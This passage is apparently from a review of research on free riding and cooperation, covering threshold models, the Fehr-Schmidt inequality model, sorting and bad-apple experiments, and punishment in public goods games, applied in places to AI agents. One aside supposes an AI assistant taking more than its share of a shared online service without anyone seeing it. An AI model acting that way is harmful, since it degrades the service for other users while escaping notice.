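In a varied population, a few demanding cooperators start defecting as soon as some free riders appear. Slightly less demanding cooperators then see more defectors, which can lead them to defect too. In a uniform population, nobody is demanding enough to start this chain.

Granovetter found the same effect in a crowd of 100 with an average riot threshold of 25 people. As the standard deviation of the thresholds rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters grows gradually to about six. Just above 12.2, nearly everybody riots. Only about 2 percent of the crowd would riot unprompted in either case. If rioting stands for defecting, the same 2 percent of free riders can leave cooperation mostly intact in one population and destroy it in another with the same average tolerance of defection.

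A threshold model doesn't always produce a tipping share, however. If required shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the proportion of people who require x or less is x, and the next round's cooperation is (1 − f) × x, the same equation as for exact matchers. People who each make an all-or-nothing choice can therefore behave, as a population, like people who adjust by degrees. Whether cooperation tips depends on how steeply the population's total response falls.

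According to the textbook chapter *Threshold Models* (2009), a resting point is stable if a small change in participation leads to a smaller change in the next round, and unstable if it leads to a larger one. In one of the chapter's examples, people's thresholds are spread so widely that a quarter always take part and an eighth never do. There is no tipping point in this case, because participation settles at two thirds wherever it starts.

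Even in that gentle case, the eighth who never take part hold others back. If the group expels them, participation immediately rises from 67 to 76 percent because the group is smaller. That is high enough to persuade some people who had been waiting for more others to take part, and their joining persuades more, until everyone left takes part. More than two thirds of the improvement comes from people whose behaviour changed. Committed free riders can therefore reduce a group's total contributions by much more than they withhold themselves, even without causing a sudden collapse.

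In small groups, the outcome also depends on chance. Granovetter imagines crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly, as in the square. About 37 percent of these crowds contain no instigator, and another 14 percent contain an instigator but nobody willing to be second. More than half of the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. For the same reason, free riding could destroy cooperation in one group of agents but not in another drawn from the same population.

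Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes outcomes depend less on a group's exact make-up. In Granovetter's altered crowd, one person joining by mistake would fill the gap that had stopped the riot. This is bad for cooperation, because an occasional unprompted defection can keep a chain of defections going past a gap that would otherwise have stopped it. The overall spread of thresholds is therefore a better guide to real groups than the one-person differences in Granovetter's example.

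### Disliking unequal earnings

The models so far take people's responses as given. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), derive them from preferences. Their players care about money, but some also dislike inequality between themselves and others. If xᵢ is what player i earns in a group of n players, that player's satisfaction is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

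where both sums run over all the other players j. The parameter α measures how much the player minds earning less than others, and β how much he or she minds earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never greater than α. They also require β to be at least 0 and below 1, because a player with β = 1 would throw money away merely to reduce a lead. In a two-person group, someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and handing it to the other person.

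In the group of four from the first section, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, a player with α = β = 0.8 earns 32 if everyone contributes everything. There is no inequality, so the player's satisfaction is also 32. Keeping everything while the others contribute would raise the player's earnings to 44 but put the player 20 tokens ahead of each of them. Satisfaction would then be only 44 − 0.8 × 20 = 28, so the player prefers to contribute.

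If one of the other three players is a free rider, a contributor earns 24 while the free rider earns 44, and the contributor's satisfaction drops to 24 − 0.8 × 20/3 = 18.7. By keeping everything, the contributor would earn 36, the same as the free rider and 20 more than each of the two remaining contributors, for a satisfaction of 36 − 0.8 × 40/3 = 25.3. The player therefore stops contributing, despite caring a great deal about fairness.

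The same comparison works for any group. Suppose k of the players give nothing and the others all give the same amount. A contributor who holds back one token gains 1 − MPCR in money. The contributor also becomes one token less behind each of the k free riders, which is worth α × k/(n − 1). Against that, the contributor is now one token ahead of each remaining contributor, which costs β × (n − 1 − k)/(n − 1). Continuing to contribute is worthwhile only if the cost is at least as large as the two gains together. Rearranging gives

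k/(n − 1) ≤ (MPCR + β − 1) / (α + β)

Proposition 4 in Fehr and Schmidt's paper builds on this condition:

- A player with β below 1 − MPCR gives nothing whatever the others do. At an MPCR of 0.4, this means any player with β below 0.6.
- If k is the number of such players and k/(n − 1) exceeds MPCR/2, there is only one equilibrium, and nobody contributes in it.
- If k/(n − 1) is below (MPCR + β − 1)/(α + β) for every other player, there are also equilibria in which all the others contribute the same positive amount.

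The limit of MPCR/2 comes from the most tolerant contributor possible in the model. The right-hand side of the condition is largest when α equals β, its minimum, and β is close to 1. It then approaches MPCR/2 but never reaches it. Any realistic contributor will give up sooner. As with Ao and Wu's cutoff, meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible, and contributing nothing remains an equilibrium at every mix of types.

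At an MPCR of 0.4, the limit is 20% of the other players. In a group of four, one free rider is a third of the other players, which is enough to end all contributions. In a group of 101, the limit is 20 of the other 100 players. The proof also rules out contributions with exactly 20 free riders, so the group can tolerate at most 19.

This seems to say that large groups are more robust, but the comparison holds the MPCR fixed, and a fixed MPCR makes the public good far more valuable as the group grows. In the group of four, each token in the pot becomes 1.6. In the group of 101 it becomes 40.4. Since this multiplier is the MPCR times n, the limit on k works out as

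k < multiplier/2 × (n − 1)/n

or slightly less than half the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.6, the limit is below 0.8 of a player, so no group of any size can carry even one free rider. To tolerate one, a group of four needs a multiplier above 2.67, and a very large group needs one just above 2.

For AI agents, it therefore matters whether one agent's restraint benefits each user by the same amount however many users there are. On a shared online service it probably doesn't, because the capacity that one assistant leaves free is divided among all the users. This is closer to the case of a fixed multiplier. As such a service grew, it could tolerate about the same number of free riders, so the share it could tolerate would shrink towards zero.

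Splitting a population into small groups can then protect some of it. If 10 percent of people are free riders and one is enough to ruin a group, 66 percent of randomly formed groups of four will escape, but only 12 percent of groups of 20 will. This assumes that everyone else dislikes earning more than others enough to contribute.

### From unequal earnings to a chain of withdrawals

The condition for contributing is also a threshold in Granovetter's sense, because it sets the largest share of non-contributors each player will tolerate. That share is smaller for players with a higher α. The preference model can therefore produce unraveling, although Fehr and Schmidt present it as a theory of equilibria and do not follow groups from round to round.

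They assume a rough distribution of preferences, chosen to fit how people bargain over dividing a sum of money. In it, 30 percent of people have β = 0, 30 percent have β = 0.25, and 40 percent have β = 0.6. For simplicity, they also assume that the people with β = 0.6 are those who most dislike being behind. Three quarters of this group have α = 1 and one quarter have α = 4.

At an MPCR of 0.5, a player with β = 0.6 tolerates up to 6.25 percent of the others giving nothing if α = 1, but only 2.2 percent if α = 4. In a group of 101 people made up almost entirely of these two types, in the same three-to-one proportions, everyone else can keep contributing if there are two free riders. A third makes the quarter with α = 4 withdraw, which pushes the share giving nothing far above 6.25 percent, so the rest withdraw too. The theoretical limit for this group, half the MPCR, would have allowed 24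 free riders.

If only three of the 101 had α = 4, those three would withdraw and the chain would stop there, because six non-contributors out of 100 is still just within what the others accept.

A strong dislike of being behind makes cooperation more fragile here, though it can support cooperation where players are able to punish free riders.

Under the preferences Fehr and Schmidt assume, only 2.56 percent of randomly formed groups of four would consist entirely of people willing to contribute at an MPCR of 0.5, so cooperation should fail in nearly every group. In the final-round results they collected from public goods games, 73 percent of 1,042 participants gave nothing. The model also predicts more cooperation at a higher MPCR. In experiments by Isaac and Walker, the share of participants who gave nothing in the final round was 83 percent at an MPCR of 0.3 and 57 percent at 0.75.

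The theory fits contribution schedules less well. At an MPCR of 0.4, it predicts that everybody with β below 0.6, or 60 percent of the assumed population, will fill in a schedule of zeros. Only 23 percent did so in Zurich. Confusion may explain some of the difference, as the experiments with computer partners suggest, but the assumed preferences could equally be too selfish.

The model also has no imperfect matchers. If all the others give the same amount, a player gives either exactly that amount or nothing, because the formula is linear and an amount in between is never best. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that linearity makes their predictions too extreme in a simpler game, where one person decides how much money to give another, and they suggest letting the dislike of being ahead vary with the size of the lead. In public goods games, the linear version leaves out imperfect matching, which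 Fischbacher and Gächter consider the main cause of the decline in contributions. The model's limits on the number of defectors therefore show which groups could sustain cooperation if they reached it, but contributions in a group within those limits might still fall for other reasons.

### What players must observe and expect

Matchers need to know only the average contribution. In the laboratory they can work it out from their own earnings, but a user of a shared service sees only how fast the service runs and has to guess how much others are holding back. Random errors in these guesses would cancel out across a large population of exact matchers, but a consistent bias would not. If there were no free riders but everyone underestimated the average by 5 percent, contributions would fall as fast as they would with 5 percent free riders and accurate guesses.

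Even random errors harm cooperation in a threshold population. Suppose that each person in the earlier example misjudges the share cooperating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, drawn anew each round. This has the same effect as widening the spread of required shares from 10 to about 14 points, and it lowers the tipping share from 19.6 to about 13 percent.

Simple threshold models also assume that everybody responds equally to everybody else. Granovetter relaxes this by letting friends count double. A person who needs to see half the crowd rioting would not join if 48 out of 100 were doing so. But if the person has 20 friends there and 15 of them are rioting, the weighted share becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. In simulations with such friendships, the crowd that would otherwise have all rioted most often ended with a single rioter, because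 people's unequal influence on each other broke the chain. The altered crowd, which stopped at one rioter without friendships, rarely went beyond five to ten with them. Who watches whom can therefore matter more than the thresholds when each person's joining depends on the one before.

People in both of these models base their expectations on experience. They expect the next round to resemble the last one, or to fall between the last one and what they expected before. Fehr and Schmidt's players instead reason from what they know about the game. They all know how contributions determine earnings, so they don't need to see what the others earned. Their choices depend on what they believe about one another's types. In a group of four at an MPCR of 0.5, if all the players believe that at least one of them is a free rider, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, even if that belief is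 false.

The order of moves can reverse the effect of a free rider. Suppose one player is selfish and the other dislikes being ahead so much that they would return cooperation. If the two choose at the same time, both defect. But if the selfish player moves first and knows the other will return cooperation, the selfish player earns more by contributing. Fehr and Schmidt cite experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously. An agent that pursues only its own user's gain might therefore still contribute if others could see its choice before making theirs and it expected them to return cooperation.

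## Experiments that vary the number of free riders

Most public goods experiments leave the number of free riders in a group to chance, which makes it hard to tell how much damage each one does. Some researchers have therefore chosen the members of each group themselves, by separating free riders from everybody else, adding a known number of free riders, or planting players who always contribute. These experiments test the models in the previous section more directly than the ordinary game can.

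### Keeping free riders apart

If free riders cause the decline in contributions, cooperation should last in groups that contain none. Gächter and Thöni (2005) tested this in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* with students in St. Gallen, who played in groups of three with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.6. The students first played a single round without knowing what would follow, so they had no strategic reason to give more or less than they wanted to. The experimenters then ranked them by contribution and grouped the three highest contributors together, then the next three, and so on down to the three lowest. Everyone learned how the ranking worked and how much their new partners had given, and each group played ten rounds together.

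In the version without punishment, 54 students played in sorted groups and 51 in random ones. The table divides both sets of groups into thirds and gives average contributions in tokens. The ten-round figures for the lowest thirds are rough estimates based on the other averages.

| Third of the groups | Sorted groups, single round | Sorted groups, ten rounds | Random groups, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
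| Top | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Lowest | 0.8 | about 8 | about 5 |
| All | 9.7 | 13.9 | 9.5 |

Gächter and Thöni divided the random groups into thirds afterwards, by how much they had given, so the top third contains the most cooperative groups that chance produced. The sorted cooperators still gave 4.3 tokens more than that top third. They also gave as much as the most cooperative random groups did in a version of the experiment where members could pay to punish one another.

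The middle groups changed the most. Their members gave half their tokens in the single round but three quarters once they played together. Gächter and Thöni speculate that many people are willing to cooperate but hold back when they fear that a strong free rider may be present.

The lowest groups, made up of people who had given almost nothing in the single round, averaged a surprisingly high 8 tokens or so, but their cooperation collapsed completely by the final round. In the top groups, some people also cut their contributions at the end, but the median was still 20. The low contributors seem to have cooperated for as long as keeping their partners cooperating might benefit them, and stopped when there was no next round.

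Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, classified people by a broader measure that combined four tasks. Their 92 participants in Trento, most of them students, played in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.5. In the first session they filled in a contribution schedule, chose between pairs of payments to themselves and another person, played 20 rounds in random groups and answered a questionnaire. The 20 rounds counted twice as much as any other task. Burlando and Guala identified 29 free riders, 32 reciprocators (their word for conditional cooperators), 17 cooperators, who give a lot whatever others do, and 14 people with no clear type.

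A week later, 76 of these people played another 20 rounds in groups of a single type.

| Type | Average contribution in random groups | Average contribution among their own type |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| Cooperators | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| Free riders | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| No clear type | 8.7 | 10.1 |

The reciprocators account for most of the improvement. They contributed nearly all their tokens until round 16, then dropped to about 12 tokens in the last few rounds. Free riders' contributions fell to 5 tokens after two rounds and reached zero in the last. Part of the rise among reciprocators could be the usual recovery after a restart, but contributions normally decline again after a restart, and here the reciprocators' did not for 16 rounds.

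Burlando and Guala told participants only that the groups would differ from those of the first session. Cooperation can therefore last in a group without free riders even if nobody has announced that there are none. *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments* (Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe, 2007) compared random groups with groups of people who had contributed similar amounts. Its participants did not know about the sorting either. The paper attributes the usual decline in random groups to cooperators, who cut their contributions when they repeatedly played with free riders. A 2004 working paper on the same project reports that sorting raised cooperators' contributions by a statistically significant amount.

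Sorting requires someone who knows who the free riders are. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers and found that cooperators were no more likely to end up with like-minded partners when people formed their own groups than when experimenters formed them. Overall cooperation was no higher in the self-formed groups, and cooperators were highly sensitive to free riders in both kinds of group.

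### Adding free riders one at a time

Sorting experiments compare groups of cooperators with groups of free riders. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) built mixed groups in *One bad apple?* to learn what a single free rider does. They had people fill in contribution schedules online, then invited those with selfish or conditionally cooperative schedules to the laboratory on a later day. There the participants played repeatedly in groups of three, covering every mix from three selfish players to three conditional cooperators. Half of the groups knew their own mix.

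Groups with more selfish players earned less because the selfish players contributed less and led the conditional cooperators to contribute less too. The effect on the conditional cooperators grew with the number of selfish players. The results were the same whether or not players knew the mix of types in their group, which suggests that the conditional cooperators were reacting to their partners' contributions rather than their types.

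In a 2009 draft of the paper, contributions declined even in groups of three conditional cooperators, which fits poorly with the sorting experiments. Participants reacted more strongly when others gave less than they had expected than when others gave more. Someone who gives 2 tokens less after a disappointment, but only 1 more after a pleasant surprise of the same size, will give less over time even if both are equally common. The result is provisional, because another of the draft's findings, that knowing the mix raised contributions, is not in the published version.

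In one group in Trento, cooperation lasted despite a free rider. Burlando and Guala had some people left over after forming the groups of a single type, and three reciprocators ended up with one free rider. If the three had matched the others' contributions exactly and the free rider had given nothing, contributions would have been close to zero by the tenth round. Instead, the group kept up what Burlando and Guala call a decent level of cooperation for 20 rounds, below that of the pure reciprocator groups but well above that of the free rider groups. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single group, and the free rider may have given something, since Burlando and Guala used that label for anyone who gave clearly less than the others.

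*How many bad apples does it take to spoil the whole barrel?* (Kerr and colleagues, 2009) examines how people respond to the number of uncooperative group members they are likely to face. Earlier research had found a "bad apple effect", in which a few uncooperative members influence the others more than the same number of cooperative members do. In two studies, the threat of exclusion from the group kept people from following the example of a few bad apples, but not when there were many, such as a majority. The threat may also work better in smaller groups.

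*The Bad Apple Effect and Social Value Orientation in Public-Goods Dilemmas* tests whether a bad apple, a group member who contributes little, affects cooperation beyond lowering the group's average. People who only matched the average would give the same amount in response to contributions of 15, 15 and 15 tokens as to contributions of 20, 20 and 5. In one of the paper's studies, with 96 participants, the researchers varied what people learned about one bad apple's contributions while controlling for the total in the group account. The bad apple reduced cooperation both among people inclined to put themselves first and those inclined to consider others.

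This effect depends on participants seeing each other's individual contributions. If one AI assistant used more than its share of an online service, it would still slow the service for everyone, but nobody would see it doing so.

### How far a free rider's influence travels

In a small group, everybody deals with the free rider directly. For cooperation to unravel in a large population, people who have never met a free rider must also cut their contributions after meeting somebody who has.

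In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed 24 people at a time in an online network where each player had five neighbours and shared a public good only with them. The shape of the network, which ranged from separate cliques to random connections, had no significant effect on average contributions. They then replaced some of the people with artificial players that either always gave everything or always gave nothing.

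The human players were about as likely to lower their contributions next to artificial players who contributed little as to raise them next to those who contributed a lot. This differs from the bad apple effect and from the stronger reaction to disappointments in the 2009 draft by de Oliveira and colleagues. But Suri and Watts found no sign that the benefit of a cooperative artificial player spread beyond its direct neighbours.

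Such an effect would be hard to find even if it existed, because it would be small. Under the average schedule in Zurich, a person gives 0.425 tokens less when others give 1 token less on average. Suppose one player in a network cuts a contribution by 10 tokens. Each neighbour sees the average of five people fall by 2 tokens and gives 0.85 tokens less. A player two steps away, with only one affected neighbour, sees the average fall by 0.17 tokens and gives 0.07 tokens less. No experiment with 24 players per network could distinguish a change that small from ordinary variation.

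The small cuts can still add up when many players make them. In a network where neighbours have no other neighbours in common, 20 people are two steps away from the player who defected, and together they would withhold another 1.4 tokens, compared with 4.25 from the direct neighbours. With schedules this flat, the influence shrinks at every step and has no noticeable effect on most of the network. It would shrink much more slowly among exact matchers, who pass on the full change they see.

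The finding is therefore encouraging for populations in which each agent deals with a few others and responds weakly to them. It applies less to a service that everyone shares, because each user is in effect a neighbour of every other.

### Where the models succeed and fail

The sorting experiments support the matching models' main prediction that cooperation can last among people who match one another closely. These results seem at first to contradict Fischbacher and Gächter, who argued that contributions fall even without free riders. If a group followed the average contribution schedule of Fischbacher and Gächter's participants, excluding the free riders, its contributions would fall from 18 tokens to 11.1, 7.4 and 5.3 in the next three rounds. But Gächter and Thöni's top groups averaged more than 18 tokens over all ten rounds.

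Some of the difference comes from who was in the groups. Burlando and Guala counted a schedule as reciprocating only if it stayed within 10 percent of exact matching. De Oliveira and colleagues accepted any schedule that rose with the others' contributions, which let in people who matched very loosely, and the decline did appear in their draft. Strict conditional cooperators seem able to sustain cooperation among themselves, but excluding free riders may not be enough to sustain it.

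The rest probably comes from the Trento players keeping the same partners throughout. Unlike players in Zurich, they could hope that giving in one round would keep their partners giving in the next. The Trento reciprocators gave less in the last few rounds, which suggests that some of their earlier giving was meant to encourage their partners to keep giving.

Repeated play also explains the theory's largest failure, its limit on free riders. At an MPCR of 0.6, Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that a single free rider is enough to prevent any contributions in a group of three. The preferences they assume imply that 60 percent of people would free ride at this MPCR, so only about 6 percent of random groups would contain no free rider. Nearly all of Gächter and Thöni's random groups should therefore have given nothing from the start. Instead, they gave 9.5 tokens on average, and contributions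 stayed fairly stable until round eight.

But the limit applies to a game played once, and the theory does better in the last round of a repeated game, which comes closest to that. Contributions dropped in the random groups, and the differences between the more and less cooperative random groups were no longer significant, while the sorted cooperators mostly kept giving everything. A free rider who expects to meet the same partners again may find it profitable to cooperate for a while, and such a player does much less damage than the models assume until the game nears its end.

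Gächter and Thöni also argue that their results are hard to reconcile with the view that contributions fall as people correct their mistakes, because a mistake about the rules should not depend on who else is in the group. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the group can affect whether people correct a mistake. If all three members give 20 tokens, each earns 36, compared with 20 if nobody gives. Someone who wrongly believes that giving raises their own earnings when others give would see nothing in those earnings to correct the belief, and would keep giving. The lowest groups are harder to explain as confusion. Their members gave almost nothing in the single round, gave much more when they played repeatedly with the same partners, and stopped when the game ended, which suggests they understood it well.

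None of these experiments can show whether cooperation collapses at a particular share of free riders, because their groups are too small. A single free rider is already 25 percent of a group of four and 33 percent of a group of three. In the threshold model of the previous section, cooperation collapsed somewhere between 5 and 40 percent, depending on how much people differed, and groups this small can't test most of the shares in that range.

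### Players who keep cooperating

The matching models also predict that a few people who always give can stop a decline. In *Suckers or Saviors?*, Weber and Murnighan (2008) call these people consistent contributors. Across four studies, they found that consistent contributors occur naturally, and that other group members contribute more and cooperate more often when one is present. The consistent contributors did not appear to lose by giving, and often gained.

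In the game from the first section, a player who always gives can come out ahead. Suppose one of the four players gives 20 tokens in every round, and the other three start at 10 and then match the average the other players gave in the previous round. The three give 13.3, 15.6 and 17.0 tokens in the next three rounds. The consistent contributor earns 20 tokens in the first round, 6 fewer than if all four had given 10. That player earns more than 26 by the third round and has made up the early losses by the sixth.

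The consistent contributor does worse if one of the other three is a free rider. The two matchers settle at contributing 10 tokens each. The consistent contributor earns 16 tokens per round, less than the 20 that everybody would have if nobody gave, and the free rider earns 36. The group still earns 104 tokens instead of 80, so the consistent contributor helps everybody else at a personal loss.

Weber and Murnighan think that a person who gives consistently influences the others by changing what they believe is normal in the group, rather than through averages. This would work best where members can see who gives what.

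The best human evidence that unraveling can stop partway comes from a much longer experiment. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play the prisoner's dilemma online on 20 consecutive weekdays. It is in effect a two-player public goods game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each game lasted ten rounds, and participants played up to 400 games with changing partners.

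When players know which round is the last, cooperation can unravel backward from it. In a ten-round game, a selfish player defects in the tenth round because there is no future cooperation to protect. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. People do not usually work through this argument, but they can learn it step by step, by finding that they earn more if they defect just before their partners do.

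For several days, the first defection in a typical game came earlier and earlier. After about a week, its timing stayed roughly the same for the remaining three weeks. About 40 percent of the participants were "resilient cooperators", who would not race to defect first even though their restraint cost them a significant amount.

A simple example shows how a minority can hold back everyone else. Two players each have 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally. They earn 30 each if both contribute everything and 20 each if neither contributes. If only one contributes, the contributor earns 15 and the other earns 35. Suppose most people plan to stop contributing in the ninth round, and one of them considers stopping in the eighth.

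- Against a partner with the same plan, defecting in the eighth round earns 35 instead of 30, and nothing changes afterwards. The gain is 5 tokens.
- A resilient cooperator would have gone on contributing in the ninth round, but now stops. The early defector gains 5 tokens in the eighth round and then earns 20 instead of 35 in the ninth, for a net loss of 10.

Selfish players gain on average from defecting earlier only if resilient cooperators make up less than a third of the population. This threshold depends on the payoffs, so a third is not an estimate for the experiment. Using a standard model of learning, Mao and colleagues predict that a large enough minority of resilient cooperators can stabilise cooperation permanently, even if most players are rational.

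This steadfast minority makes cooperation profitable for the rest, so even people who care only about money cooperate for most of the game. The unconditional cooperators in the previous section did not change these incentives, and they kept giving while the others gave up.

Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for larger groups. First, a player facing one partner can stop cooperating with that partner alone, while a player who withdraws in a public goods game hurts everyone in the group, including the resilient cooperators. Second, 40 percent is a large share of resilient cooperators. Thöni and Volk found very few participants who give a fixed positive amount whatever others do, although resilient cooperators differ from these participants because they do respond to a partner who defects.

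### Forest groups in Ethiopia

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) checked whether a group's mix of types matters outside the laboratory. They studied 49 groups in Ethiopia, each of which managed a shared forest. Every member benefits from a healthy forest but gains privately by taking more wood or leaving the work of protecting it to others. The researchers used an experimental game to measure the share of conditional cooperators in each group, and compared this share with the condition of the group's forest.

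The share of conditional cooperators varied from group to group, and groups with a larger share managed their forests better. All the models predict a relationship in this direction, and these groups were far larger and longer-lived than any in a laboratory.

The comparison cannot fully establish cause and effect. People who live beside a well-managed forest may have learned to expect cooperation from their neighbours, and so fill in more cooperative schedules. Rustagi and his colleagues found that conditional cooperators put more effort into monitoring the forest for misuse. The healthier forests are therefore partly a result of catching free riders, which no player in the basic public goods game can do. If conditional cooperators could have responded to free riders only by cutting more wood themselves, a high share of conditional cooperators might have protected the forest much less.

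### The 25 percent figure

Discussions of how a minority can change a population often cite the figure of 25 percent. It comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, in which Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had 194 people play in ten online groups. In each round, paired players saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name.

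The experimenters then added confederates who always proposed the same new name. Confederates made up between 15 and 35 percent of the players, depending on the group. When they made up about 25 percent or more, they could get the rest of the group to adopt the new name, but smaller shares had little lasting effect.

Unlike the public goods game, this game rewards players for matching each other, so when everybody uses the same name, a player who tries another one alone loses money. The confederates kept making this losing choice because the experimenters had instructed them to. In the public goods game, a player who defects alone gains 12 tokens in every round, so other players who look only at earnings have a reason to copy even a single free rider at once. They have no such reason to copy a small minority with an unpopular name.

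In the naming game, if a quarter of the players can replace the first name with a second, another quarter can later bring the first one back, and the group is equally well off with either name. In public goods games, by contrast, removing the free riders after cooperation has collapsed may not restore it.

Even for conventions, the minority needed to tip a population is not always 25 percent, and it is larger when people remember more encounters. A minority below half can win because people judge by a limited number of recent encounters, and some of them happen to meet the minority unusually often. Those who see a majority for the new name switch to it, which makes it more common for everyone else. If the minority makes up 25 percent, a person who remembers five encounters has about a 10 percent chance that most of them were with the minority, compared with 1.4 percent for a person who remembers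 twelve.

The figure would be more relevant if enough people preferred to cooperate whenever others did. Mutual cooperation would then be an equilibrium, as it is for the conditional cooperators in Ao and Wu's model, and there would be a tipping share. But its size would depend on how strong that preference was and how much a person would lose by being the only one to cooperate, and neither has a counterpart in a game about names.

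Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeated the naming game with populations of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. The models settled on shared names without central instruction, and committed minorities could overturn them. The size of the minority needed varied between models, partly because models have built-in preferences for some names, which can make a convention easier to overturn in one direction than in the other. A population of agents could be biased towards cooperation or defection in the same way, but the naming game cannot measure that because no agent in it gains by defecting alone.

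## Experiments in which free riders can be punished

In the basic public goods game, a cooperator can respond to a free rider only by giving less, which hurts the other cooperators too. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce a particular person's earnings. Contributions rose sharply, and in groups that stayed together they came close to the maximum. Later experiments found that punishment usually raises contributions but often costs a group more than it gains from the increase.

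### The punishment stage

The 112 participants were students in Zurich, none of them in economics. They played the four-player game from the first section. A round with punishment had two stages:

1. All four players contribute at the same time, as in the basic game, and earn money from the pot.
2. They see what each of the others gave and can assign up to ten punishment points to each of them. Every point removes 10 percent of what its target earned in the first stage, until nothing is left.

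The punisher pays for the points. One point costs 1 token and two cost 2, but the cost then rises faster, to 9 tokens for five points and 30 for ten.

Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The contributors earn 24 tokens each and the free rider earns 44. If each contributor then assigns the free rider one punishment point, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and ends up with 30.8, slightly less than the 32 each player earns when all four contribute everything. Each contributor pays one token to punish and ends up with 23.

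A player who cares only about money would not assign a punishment point, because it costs a token and earns nothing in the same round. If all players are selfish and know this about one another, nobody punishes, so nobody expects to be punished and nobody contributes.

Fehr and Gächter tried to remove any selfish reason to punish. For 72 participants, a computer formed new groups at random before every round. The other 40 kept the same partners for ten rounds, but the computer shuffled the order in which it listed the partners' contributions, so nobody could follow one person from round to round. Players learned how many punishment points they had received in total but not who had assigned them. Everyone also played ten rounds without punishment, either before or after the ten rounds with it.

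### Contributions with and without punishment

The table gives average contributions in tokens.

| Groups | Without punishment, all rounds | Without punishment, last round | With punishment, all rounds | With punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of participants gave all 20 tokens in the last round when punishment was allowed. When the same participants played without punishment, 53 percent gave nothing in the last round. Punishing someone in the last round can't raise later contributions, so any selfish players who still gave must have expected others to punish them at a loss.

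Each session with random reshuffling had only 24 people, so participants were bound to meet some people more than once, although they could not recognise them. The 1999 working-paper version by Fehr and Gächter describes another test in which no two participants met twice. Contributions and punishment in that test did not differ significantly from those in the randomly reshuffled groups.

Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of their group, and they punished larger shortfalls more heavily. In the fixed groups, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, and so lost about two thirds of their first-stage earnings. Fehr and Gächter estimate that each token below the average brought another 0.42 points in fixed groups and 0.24 in changing ones. At typical earnings, a player who withheld a token therefore gained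 0.6 tokens by keeping it, but lost about 1.3 to punishment in fixed groups and about 0.65 in changing ones.

This weaker deterrent may help explain why contributions in the changing groups stayed near 12 tokens. Fehr and Gächter also point out that those players had no shared history that would let them develop a common standard. Their contributions still varied widely in the last round, when the most common amount, 15 tokens, made up only 14 percent of choices.

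In fixed groups, players who received punishment points after giving less than 20 tokens gave more in the next round in 89 percent of cases, with an average increase of 4.6 tokens. In changing groups, the figures were 78 percent and 3.8 tokens. Some of these players might have given more anyway, because someone who gives unusually little in one round is likely to give closer to their usual amount in the next.

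### Recovery after a decline

In the threshold model described earlier, removing the free riders after a collapse did not restore cooperation, because everyone who remained was waiting for others to start. In the Zurich experiments, cooperation recovered as soon as players could punish one another, even though the free riders were still present.

Six of the fixed groups first played ten rounds without punishment, and their contributions fell to about 3 tokens by the tenth. When punishment became possible, all six immediately gave more than they had in their first round, and they averaged over 18 tokens in the last round. In one group, all four players gave nothing in the last round without punishment and everything in the last round with it. Contributions in the changing groups that played in this order rose from 2.0 tokens to 13.1.

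Some of the immediate jump in contributions could be the usual recovery when a game restarts. But the groups that played with punishment first also restarted after ten rounds, and their contributions dropped at once. Four fixed groups averaged 18 tokens in their last round with punishment and less than 4 in their last round without it. Punishment therefore restored cooperation while it was available but did not create a lasting habit of giving.

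Punishment also changed the behaviour of people who had mostly given nothing. Fehr and Gächter counted participants as free riders if they gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. By that measure, 20 percent of people in fixed groups and 53 percent in changing groups were free riders. The second figure is about twice the share usually found using contribution schedules, probably because it includes conditional cooperators who had given up cooperating. When others could punish them, these free riders gave 10 to 12 tokens more per round. Moderate cooperation was therefore possible even where about half the participants had mostly stopped contributing.

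### How many enforcers it takes

In some environments, a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate, according to *The nature of human altruism* (2003). Proposition 5 in Fehr and Schmidt's paper on inequality gives conditions under which this is possible.

Punishment in their model is simpler than in the Zurich experiment. It costs c tokens to take 1 token from another player, with c between 0 and 1. If c is 0.2, a player who spends 1 token removes 5. The group of n players contains n′ enforcers, who dislike inequality enough to contribute and to punish, while everyone else cares only about money. An enforcer must meet two conditions:

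- MPCR + β ≥ 1, so that he or she is willing to contribute if everyone else does.
- c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α) − (n′ − 1)(α + β)], so that he or she is willing to punish.

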